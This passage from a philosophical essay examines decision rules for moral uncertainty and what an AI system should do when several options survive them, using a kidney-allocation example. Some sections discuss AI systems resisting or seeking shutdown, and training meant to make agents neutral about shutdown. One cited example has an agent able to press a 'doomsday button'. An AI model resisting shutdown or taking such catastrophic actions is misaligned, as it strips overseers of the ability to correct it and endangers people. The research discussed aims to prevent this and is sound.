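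On Moss's account, as Lennertz explains it, an agent with an imprecise credence acts on whichever precise credence she currently identifies with, and she may sometimes switch to another without new evidence. Moss thinks people can't usually switch as quickly as Elga's case requires, so refusing both of his bets is typically irrational.

A more radical reply denies that a person's earlier and later choices have to fit together. *Winning isn't enough* (DiGiovanni and Clifton 2024) mentions Brian Hedden's view that a person is in effect a different decision-maker at different times. On that view, the decision-maker who considers Bet B has no duty to avoid a result that looked bad to the one who considered Bet A.

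These replies seem more plausible for someone agonising over her mother than for an institution. A foundation that refuses a hundred roads and a hundred reserves gives up a large gain according to each theory, and it could have known this in advance. The people it might have helped would probably not accept its officers' repeated changes of mind as a justification.

### Choosing whole plans

A natural repair is to apply the rules to plans instead of single choices. The charity then has four options: accept both projects (5, 5), accept only the road (15, −10), accept only the reserve (−10, 15), or refuse both (0, 0). Dominance excludes only refusing both. In Case Two, it excludes only going up at both points. Gustafsson suggests that a slightly stronger version of his principle, which amounts to the dominance rule for plans, may be as close as anyone can get to maximising expected value without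 exchange rates.

Francis and Gustafsson give some support to judging wholes, though their cases involve gambles rather than series of choices. Suppose someone can't rank being a lawyer against being a poet, even if either job paid a dollar more. One gamble makes her a lawyer if a coin lands heads and a poet if it lands tails. Another makes her a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, with an extra dollar either way. However the coin lands, she won't prefer the second gamble's result to the first's.

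Francis and Gustafsson argue that she should still prefer the second gamble before the toss. It offers the same chance of each career, so it is just as good for her fulfilment, and it is better for her income. In their view, she should care about fulfilment and income rather than about whether she has an overall preference between the final outcomes. The charity could reason similarly about its two projects. It can't rank either one against refusing, but both T1 and T2 favour accepting the pair.

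But the charity also has to carry out its plan. Suppose it decides to refuse the road and accept the reserve. Once it has refused the road, it can no longer have both projects, and both rules permit it to refuse the reserve as well. It must therefore stick to its plan even though the rules, applied again at that point, would let it abandon the plan, which philosophers call resolute choice.

Gustafsson has two objections to resolute choice as a defence of following one's favourite theory. The agent would have to ignore moral evidence that arrives after she adopts her plan, and it is hard to see why the time of adoption should have special authority. His point about evidence has less force against the minimal rules, because a plan can specify different choices for different evidence. If each theory values a plan by its expected value and gives a choice point some chance of being reached, a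 plan that survives dominance never includes a choice there that is worse on every theory than an available alternative, because substituting that alternative would improve the plan on every theory. So keeping to the plan may take away some of her freedom, but it doesn't make her choose something the rule would exclude at the time.

A related paper, De Cooman and Troffaes's *Dynamic Programming for Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Gain*, makes optimal plans easier to find under maximality. It shows that an agent can construct one by solving an equation step by step, as in standard dynamic programming. It also shows that this method fails for a rule that ranks plans only by their worst cases.

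Gustafsson's point about timing is harder to answer, and Elga makes a similar one. Elga describes Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence in rain. In one situation she is offered Bet B after refusing Bet A, and in another she is offered only B. Her beliefs and the consequences of her choice about B are the same in both. Yet if she must follow her plans, she has to accept B after refusing A, but may refuse it when it is the only offer. Elga thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is implausible unless Sally minds breaking them.

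The repair therefore gives up a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, on which options that are no longer available make no difference to what an agent should choose. He thinks anyone certain that only consequences matter should find the principle compelling, but he grants that it may look less plausible otherwise. On a theory about promises or fairness, it might matter how the agent came to face a choice. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about series of choices are too strong and that agents with imprecise credences can choose reasonably over time. Still, informed people reasonably dispute whether lost options matter, so a minimal rule that relies on plans now depends on a contested premise.

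### Letting past choices restrict later ones

An agent could instead let each choice narrow her range of weightings. In the version for credences that Elga considers, when his agent refuses Bet A, her credence in rain narrows from 0.1–0.8 to 0.6–0.8, and she must then accept Bet B. He objects that people shouldn't change their beliefs without evidence. Someone unsure about the weather would have to become confident of rain because she put on a poncho, or of a dry day because she put on a suede jacket.

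This objection seems weaker when the range comes from vague exchange rates. If the charity refuses the road, it could then take the weight on T1 to be at most 0.4, which would require it to accept the reserve. Refusing the road is no evidence about which theory is true, but if there is no fact about the exchange rate, adopting one doesn't mean forming a belief without evidence. Lennertz mentions Ruth Chang's similar view that in hard choices people can create reasons for one option by an act of will.

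The added premise is that a choice can commit an agent to a view about the weights. Each choice can then narrow the range of weights, and nothing widens it again. The uncomfortable consequence is that after many choices the agent may be left with almost a single weighting, which will depend partly on the order in which her options happened to arrive.

Narrowing also doesn't help in Case Two, because the agent reaches only one of a and b. If she goes up at a, there is no later choice to restrict. Her plan is bad because she would also have gone up at b. A rule that excludes the plan must therefore depend on what she would have done if the news had been different.

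The last alternative Elga considers is to call the series irrational without calling any choice in it irrational. Refusing A would be permissible, and so would refusing B, but refusing both would be irrational. He replies that this still treats Sally differently in her two situations, since refusing B makes her irrational only if she has already refused A. The proposal also gives an agent little help in deciding about B, because she has to know whether to judge by the series or the single choice.

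### Dynamic maximality

The most developed version of choosing by plans comes from work on AI systems with incomplete preferences. Elliott Thornley has proposed that gaps in a system's preferences could help keep it willing to shut down when someone presses a button. John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that such gaps would lead it to follow dominated strategies. Sami Petersen answered this objection in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality.

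The rule refines one for single choices that Richard Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Petersen's rule, an agent finds, at each choice, the available plans that are acceptable from her current perspective. She then discards any that, from an earlier perspective, were worse than an alternative, and may follow any plan that remains. Petersen proves that, under certain conditions, an agent who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. One proof covers agents who plan afresh at every step, provided that the chances of events don't depend on what they plan to do afterwards. Another covers agents who work backwards from their last choice, and doesn't require that condition.

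DiGiovanni and Clifton use Petersen's rule to show that people can have imprecise credences and still avoid sure losses. In the discussion below *Winning isn't enough*, a commenter asked whether an agent could recompute her acceptable plans at each step and choose among them by some further criterion. The reply was that she would probably choose inconsistently over time, unless she also ruled out plans that were dominated from an earlier perspective. The guarantee against sure losses therefore depends on giving that earlier perspective some authority, which Hedden denies it has.

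Judging plans can also exclude options that look harmless on their own. In an example from the same discussion, a friend is about to give $1,000 to research on AI alignment. She will give $2,000 if her adviser recommends the research and nothing if he advises against it. He has no idea whether it does more good than harm, but he can look for a new consideration, which is equally likely to raise or lower his estimate slightly. If each dollar is worth v and the consideration changes this by d, giving no advice is worth 1,000v. Recommending the research only if the consideration is favourable is worth

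½ · 2,000 · (v + d) + ½ · 0 = 1,000v + 1,000d

which is higher whether v is positive or negative. So he shouldn't look and then stay silent, although he may still be unable to tell whether the research is worth funding. A reply in the discussion was that looking has side effects of its own, so this doesn't settle whether he should look in the first place. The calculation also needs exact odds for what he will find.

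A remaining worry, which Petersen calls trammelling, is that an agent who follows such a rule for long enough will behave as if her preferences were complete. He argues that this confuses what she does with what she was permitted to do. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water may pick the hay arbitrarily. Anyone who sees it walking can predict where it will stop, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. He also proves that some options will always remain unranked for agents who don't foresee all their future options.

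A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule just moves all the trammelling to the first step. This seems right about behaviour. An agent who can foresee all her choices picks one plan at the start and then acts as definitely as someone with a complete ranking. Unlike that person, though, she could permissibly have picked another plan, and she never had to claim that hers was better.

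## What an AI system does when several options survive

A person whose rule permits several options can pick one, but a computer program can do so only if somebody has written an instruction for picking. An AI system that helps with moral choices always produces some result, even if it is an empty answer. If its designer follows Eckersley and leaves some outcomes unranked, or uses the dominance or maximality rule, she has to decide in advance what the system does when more than one option is left.

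### What a designer has to specify

The system first needs a list of moral theories. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, leave this list to the people who must approve the system before use, such as its owners, its regulators and those it affects. These groups may well want different lists, and adding a single theory can block many of the dominance rule's verdicts.

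The designer then needs a way to score actions under each theory. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, trained one language model each for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics on examples labelled by crowdworkers. They combined the scores by maximising expected choiceworthiness, with equal credence in each theory, and report that the results correlate to some extent with commonsense morality. But they acknowledge that the labels don't quite match the theories. For the utilitarian examples, the workers rated only the well-being of the person described in each sentence, whereas a utilitarian would count everyone affected. The deontological score is the model's estimate of the probability that an action is permissible, which isn't the same as the strength of a duty.

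Learned scores cause a particular problem for dominance because many of its verdicts depend on ties. Suppose a theory is indifferent between Jane's risotto and the foie gras. A trained model will hardly ever give two dishes exactly the same score. It might score one at 0.70 and the other at 0.71, and the foie gras is about as likely as the risotto to get the higher score. If the foie gras gets it, the risotto no longer dominates.

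If the designer treats small differences as ties, the rule can exclude every option when there are three or more theories. Suppose three options score (0, 2, 4), (4, 0, 2) and (2, 4, 0) on three theories, and differences of 2 or less count as ties. The second option beats the first by 4 on one theory and ties with it on the others, so it excludes the first. In the same way, the third excludes the second, and the first excludes the third.

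Maximality also needs a range of weightings, which is no easier to choose for a machine than for a charity. Both rules need a list of options, which might be single actions or whole plans, and the designer might shorten the list before applying any moral theory. Kolker and colleagues remove plans that exceed a cost budget, because an investment system that always preferred the more ethical plan might donate to charity until its owner went bankrupt. This is sensible, but it lets the owner decide how much the system may spend on acting ethically.

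### One kidney, four patients

Suppose a hospital asks an AI assistant who should receive a donated kidney. The assistant uses two theories. T1 counts how much longer a patient would live with the transplant, and T2 gives priority to patients who will die soonest without one. The admissible weights on T1 run from 0.3 to 0.7. (Real allocation involves medical and legal constraints that this example ignores.)

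| Option | T1 | T2 | Total at w = 0.3 | Total at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 4 | 8.8 | 15.2 |
| Ben | 8 | 10 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Dev | 12 | 7 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Mia | 15 | 3 | 6.6 | 11.4 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dominance excludes giving the kidney to nobody, and it excludes Mia because Ana is ahead of her on both theories. Dev survives dominance because T2 ranks him above Ana, but maximality excludes him because Ana has the higher total at both ends of the range. That leaves Ana and Ben. Ben is ahead of Ana when the weight on T1 is below one third, and behind her when it is above.

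The rules have narrowed the options, but the hospital still has one kidney and two patients. If the assistant does nothing and nobody else steps in, the kidney spoils, which is worse on both theories than every other option. So a designer who programs the assistant to act only when a single option remains, which might seem safest, has told it to choose an option that the rules exclude.

Doing nothing isn't always a bad choice. If a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the system diverts it towards one, a theory that counts only the harm an agent causes ranks standing by as best, so standing by survives dominance. But a system that stands by whenever it is unsure will follow that theory every time, even if its designer has little credence in it, and whether causing harm is worse than allowing it is highly contested. The designer therefore needs to include inaction among the options,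 score it on every theory, and find some other way to choose between Ana and Ben.

### Picking at random

The assistant could toss a coin, which gives Ana and Ben an equal chance without requiring anyone to claim that one of them has the stronger case. But if the assistant picks evenly among the surviving options, the odds depend on how the options are listed. If either of two surgeons could operate on Ana, and the list includes both possibilities, she has a two-thirds chance of being chosen. To avoid this, the designer has to say which differences between options matter morally.

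People also disagree about whether chance should play any part in the choice. Kolker and colleagues leave random plans out of their system, partly for simplicity and partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. Defenders of lotteries in rescue cases think randomness can be acceptable. A system that includes their view among its moral theories should also include a coin toss as an option, so that it can score the coin toss under that view.

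A more serious danger is that the surviving options may include a terrible one. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) describes an agent that can press a "doomsday button", which might shut down the entire internet forever. Pressing it is very bad under theories that hold 99.9% of the agent's credence, and very good under a theory that holds the other 0.1% and counts all technology as bad. The paper uses this example to criticise voting systems that pick a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, and then act on it. Such a system has a 0.1% chance of pressing the button at each decision, and about a 63% chance of having pressed it after 1,000 decisions.

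Picking at random, with equal probability, among the options that survive dominance is much worse. In one example, an agent can press a disastrous button that an anti-technology theory favors, or take one of two other options, which the main theories rank differently. All three options survive, so the agent has a one-in-three chance of pressing the button the first time it chooses. Maximality can exclude the button only if the designer limits how much the anti-technology theory can have at stake. Random picking is tolerable only after a filter has removed the disastrous options, which dominance alone doesn't guarantee.

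### Applying a second rule

The designer could instead add a rule that ranks the surviving options. Researchers in automated planning have several such rules. They often work with Markov decision processes, which model choices made in sequence. Each model lists the states a system can be in, its actions in each state, the chances of moving to other states, and a reward for each move. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers a planner who knows only that the rewards belong to some set, and chooses the plan that does best under the worst rewards in it. In one of its examples, the best choice is to randomise with a probability of ½.

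Another rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest regret across the weightings is smallest. An option's regret under a given weighting is how far its total falls short of the highest total. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies this rule to uncertain rewards.

Both rules choose Ana. Her lowest total is 8.8 and Ben's is 8.6. Her largest regret is 0.6, at a weight of 0.3, while Ben's is 6.6, at a weight of 0.7. But the agreement disappears if the assistant may hold a lottery with any odds. If Ana's chance is p, the lottery's total is

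9.4 − 0.6p at w = 0.3, and 8.6 + 6.6p at w = 0.7

The lower of these is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/9. The lottery's regret is 0.6p at one end and 6.6(1 − p) at the other, and the larger of these is smallest at p = 11/12. So the first cautious rule gives Ana an 11% chance of the kidney, and the second gives her a 92% chance.

Another problem with applying the worst-case rule to moral theories is that its choice can depend on where each theory's zero point is set. Adding 10 to every value on T1 leaves the theory unchanged, because its zero point was arbitrary. But Ana's totals at the two ends become 11.8 and 22.2, and Ben's become 12.4 and 15.6. Ben now has the higher minimum, so the rule switches from Ana to Ben, even without lotteries. To use the rule, the designer must be able to compare the theories' zero points as well as the sizes of their units, which is more than maximising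 expected choiceworthiness requires.

Regret doesn't have this problem, because a constant added to every option cancels out. But regret depends on which other options are available. A new option that does very well under some weighting raises the regret of the others under that weighting, which can reverse the order of Ana and Ben. A designer who adopts either rule needs a reason to prefer its kind of caution, and informed people disagree about both rules.

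### Falling back on a default

A default uses no calculation. The hospital might offer the kidney to whoever has waited longest, a rule that is predictable and hard to manipulate. But if Mia has waited longest, the default picks a patient whom dominance has excluded. The designer can avoid this by applying the default only to the remaining patients, Ana and Ben, so that the hospital offers the kidney to whichever of them has waited longer.

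Waiting time then determines who lives, although neither T1 nor T2 gives it any weight. If it matters morally, one of the theories being considered should have included it. Otherwise, the default is arbitrary and will keep favouring the same kind of patient. Patients who can't join the waiting list early, perhaps because they live far from a hospital, would have a reasonable complaint. A coin toss is also arbitrary, but it spreads the burden across different people.

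### Asking a person

Asking the transplant team to decide is also an option with consequences, even though it spares the assistant from settling anything contested. Suppose the team needs a day to meet, the delay would reduce the value of a transplant by 10% on both theories, and the team is equally likely to choose Ana or Ben. Asking is worth 12.6 on T1 and 6.3 on T2, while an immediate coin toss between the two patients is worth 14 and 7. If the theories value lotteries by their expected values, the coin toss dominates asking.

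Most people would still want the assistant to ask, for two good reasons. The doctors may know something about the patients that the assistant doesn't, in which case their choice will be better than a coin toss. It may also matter in itself that people make such decisions and can answer for them. This second reason is a moral premise, so the calculation leaves it out if neither theory on the assistant's list includes it.

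One solution is to keep deference out of the calculation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a machine that tries to satisfy a person's preferences but is unsure what they are. Each act combines a choice about whether to shut down with a choice about everything else. The person sends a shutdown instruction and a record of her choices from earlier sets of options. One of the paper's conditions is that preferences about shutting down and preferences about other matters are independent. A hospital could similarly require the assistant to refer every close case to the team, whatever the theories imply. I think this is the right approach for decisions as grave as a transplant, but it has to be justified by a view about who should have authority, not by how little the filter assumes.

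The designer also has to choose whom the assistant asks. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier study in which people chose between pairs of kidney patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Across the 14 pairs, about 17% of answers went against the majority. A patient's chances could therefore depend on who was on duty. Asking a large panel and following the majority would reduce this variation but bring back a voting rule.

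### Could a higher rule choose between the rules?

Uncertainty about rules seems to call for another rule that takes the uncertainty into account. The most detailed test of this idea for imprecise credences is a thesis by van Capelleveen (2022), *Effective Altruism and Decision-Making for the Clueless*. He imagines a donor named Nina, whose beliefs are too vague for a single probability function. Two functions fit them, and they give her three options these expected values:

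| Recipient | First function | Second function | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 7.5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 7.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Patient Philanthropy Fund | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

Maximality permits all three, because none beats another on both functions. E-admissibility, which van Capelleveen calls Liberal, forbids the Patient Philanthropy Fund, because the fund is best on neither. Susanna Rinard's rule, Moderate, permits an option that is best on every function, forbids one that is best on none, and leaves the permissibility of any other option indeterminate. Moderate therefore forbids the fund and leaves the permissibility of the other two indeterminate.

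An AI system in Nina's position that is unsure which of the three rules is right could follow the one it finds most plausible. Van Capelleveen notes that Mogensen implicitly does this when he draws practical conclusions from maximality, and that the objections to following one's favourite moral theory apply here too. If the system has 40% credence in maximality and 30% in each of the others, it may support the fund even though it has 60% credence in rules that forbid this.

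The system could also apply dominance across the rules, a test added here to van Capelleveen's example. The malaria charity does at least as well as the fund under each of the three rules, and better under two, so dominance excludes the fund. Even a tiny credence in E-admissibility would have been enough to exclude it. But if the system also has some credence in ranking options by their lowest expected value, a rule that permits only the fund, then dominance no longer excludes any of the three options.

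Van Capelleveen argues that no single higher rule is adequate. The higher rules he considers were designed for precise credences, and they can handle imprecise ones only by borrowing from rules such as maximality or E-admissibility. Someone who adopts one of them would have to claim, implausibly in his view, that doubts about maximality should affect a choice but doubts about a higher rule modelled on maximality should not.

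The alternative is an endless series of higher rules, as in Weatherson's regress. Van Capelleveen describes a case in which the rules disagree at every level, so no option ever gets a verdict. But every rule the agent takes seriously permits at least one option, so she can be certain that something is permissible. The procedure is supposed to reflect her beliefs, yet it contradicts this certainty.

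Van Capelleveen concludes that uncertainty about these rules should not affect what an agent does. The agent should follow whichever rule is correct, even if it is completely unclear which one that is. This may be true of rationality, but nobody can program a machine to follow the correct rule without specifying the rule. In practice, the regress ends where the designer stops writing rules. A designer who stops at maximality and a coin toss has taken a position on a question that decision theorists haven't settled. Van Capelleveen's argument gives her a reason to say so instead of adding another rule that hides the choice.

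### Voting agents

Researchers have built several systems that handle conflicts between moral theories, mostly in small artificial worlds. In an early attempt, Ecoffet and Lehman used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more reward. Their agents moved around grids based on the trolley problem and had to act under both a utilitarian theory, which counted everyone harmed, and a deontological theory, which counted only harms that the agent caused. Since there was no agreed exchange rate between the two theories, the agents used a voting procedure to combine them.

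In the first method, Nash voting, each theory has a separately trained program that votes for or against actions on its behalf. (This differs from the Nash bargaining solution that Kaczmarek and colleagues use.) Every program has the same voting budget. The agent multiplies the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. When there was only one choice, each program used its whole budget, so the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. When a second trolley problem with unknown stakes followed, the programs learned to save some of their budget if the first choice mattered less.

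Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In one version of the trolley problem, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit a larger group.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing (X people hit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly as good as pushing according to the first theory, and much better according to the second. Nash voting never chose diverting, apart from minor glitches. The second method, variance voting, rescales the theories to equal variance, as MacAskill and colleagues do, and adds up the scores weighted by credence. It chose diverting when credences were fairly even, and it responded to the number of people at risk even in a single choice.

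Ecoffet and Lehman prove that variance voting, once its training has converged, never picks an action that some alternative dominates. They suspect that Nash voting sometimes does. But adding an action that neither theory would ever choose can change the result of variance voting, a flaw that dominance can help to fix. When they added a doomsday action worth −300 to the utilitarian and −10 to the deontologist, the agent stood by in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley.

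A single choice shows why. Suppose the trolley will hit five people unless the agent diverts it towards one. The utilitarian scores are −1 for diverting and −5 for doing nothing, and the deontological scores are −1 and 0. With only these two actions, rescaling makes the gap the same size on both theories, so the agent diverts the trolley if it is more than 50% confident in utilitarianism. With the doomsday action included, the standard deviation is about 140 on the utilitarian theory and 4.5 on the deontological one. The utilitarian gap of 4 shrinks to 0.029, while the deontological gap of 1 shrinks only to 0.22. The agent now needs about 89% confidence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley. (The trained agents average the spread over many situations, so their exact thresholds differ.)

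Removing dominated actions before the vote restores the 50% threshold. Ecoffet and Lehman mention this remedy but rightly doubt that it generalises easily. If the agent had slight credence in a third theory that favoured the doomsday action, that action would no longer be dominated and would distort the vote again. Still, the example suggests that the dominance rule could be useful even in a system that ranks every option.

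### Filtering first and arguing afterwards

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* describes a system that first finds all the plans that no other plan dominates, then applies a second rule to them. That rule is based on Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection, in which one imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes.

In the system of Kolker and colleagues, a theory has a complaint against a plan if another plan could have produced a better outcome and also looked better in advance. In their simplest example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it can later regret missing a chance to save lives. If it researches the drug and fails, there is no complaint, because the gamble was the better choice at the time. The system adds up the probabilities of complaints from all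 the theories and picks a plan with the lowest sum.

The system was tested on a standard case about stealing medicine. Hal is diabetic, has lost his insulin and may die before his next delivery. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it, and she may need it herself. One theory counted only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's. Eight plans survived the dominance filter. When the theories had equal rank, the system chose to have Hal steal the insulin, with a complaint score of 0.109. Adding a theory that absolutely forbids stealing raised the score to 0.237 but didn't change the plan. When Carla's welfare took priority over Hal's, the system chose to have him wait at home.

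The filter therefore left the hard question open, and the ranking of the theories settled it. The complaint score also involves contested choices. It adds up complaints theory by theory, so listing two versions of the theory against stealing would apparently count the same complaints twice and could change the verdict.

Kolker and colleagues mention that planners could save time by keeping only plans that are best under some weighting, but they decided against this because it might discard the plan with the fewest complaints. Their second rule can therefore select the kind of compromise that maximality may keep and E-admissibility excludes. They recommend their method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny, because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially.

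### How many plans are left

Work on uncertain rewards suggests how many options survive in larger problems. In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim (2012) developed a fast way to find every plan that is best for at least one possible reward function. They call these plans "nondominated", but in the terms used here they are E-admissible, and maximality would keep at least as many. Oh and Kim tested the method on random problems with five actions in each state. Rewards could vary along two to four dimensions, which play much the same role as the weights on different theories.

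| States | Dimensions of uncertainty | Possible plans | Average number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | about 10¹¹ | 30.5 |
| 32 | 3 | about 10²² | 716.4 |
| 64 | 3 | about 10⁴⁴ | 1,252.2 |
| 64 | 4 | about 10⁴⁴ | 10,696.8 |

The filter removes almost all plans but still leaves far too many for a person to compare. In the 64-state problems, adding one dimension of uncertainty multiplied the number of surviving plans by more than eight. These problems don't involve ethics, and a system with four moral theories might face easier or harder ones. Still, they make it doubtful that a machine could just show a person the surviving plans and let her pick. *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* (2017) proposes this approach for planning problems where the probabilities of events are uncertain.

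Oh and Kim use minimax regret to choose among the surviving plans. They found that considering a sample of these plans was usually enough. In the largest problems, about 840 plans brought the maximum regret to within 1% of the best possible value, in about half a minute. Computing time therefore isn't a strong objection to applying a second rule, at least in problems of this size, but the designer still has to defend regret as the right standard.

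### Training a system not to have a preference

Other researchers have tried to train gaps into a system's preferences directly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who wanted agents that would neither resist nor seek shutdown. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could press a button that made the game last longer. Cullen and colleagues aimed for agents with preferences only between games of the same length. Such an agent tries to collect as many coins as it can in the time it has, but has no preference between a short game and a long one.

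The researchers used a new reward function to train the agents to choose at random among the available game lengths. They scored the agents for neutrality, which is highest when every length is equally likely, and for usefulness, which compares the coins they collected with the most possible in a game of that length. They concluded that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown.

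In these experiments, the designers wanted the system to have a gap and to choose at random. Under maximality, a gap arises because theories disagree, and random choice is an awkward way to pick among the surviving options. The experiments therefore don't show that a system can learn to have gaps exactly where moral theories conflict. That would be much harder, because the system would need to recognise such conflicts in new situations.

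### What language models do with close cases

Dickerson and colleagues asked language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta which of two patients should receive a kidney. Like people, the models mostly favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, but their answers were far more uniform. Each model chose the less popular patient between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time, compared with 17% for people. When the researchers offered a coin flip as a third choice, the models rarely took it, although people often express indecision in such cases. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often but didn't fully reproduce the human pattern.

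These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a designer can't expect a language model to detect that the choice between Ana and Ben is close. If she wants the model to apply maximality, she probably has to build the filter and the final step explicitly, or train the model to carry them out.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested the dominance or maximality rule on its own as a moral rule for an AI system. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) comes close with a measure of how often language-model agents choose an option that everyone affected prefers and that the relevant authority permits. If c is the share of trials in which an agent chooses this option, its score is

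P = 2c − 1

which is 1 for a perfect record and 0 for guessing. The measure concerns agreement among people, not among moral theories, but it could be adapted. For ambiguous cases the paper has a separate score for decisiveness, which is 1 if the agent always makes the same choice and 0 if it chooses each way half the time. An agent that never took a dominated option, and tossed a fair coin whenever two options survived, would get full marks on the first measure and none on the second.
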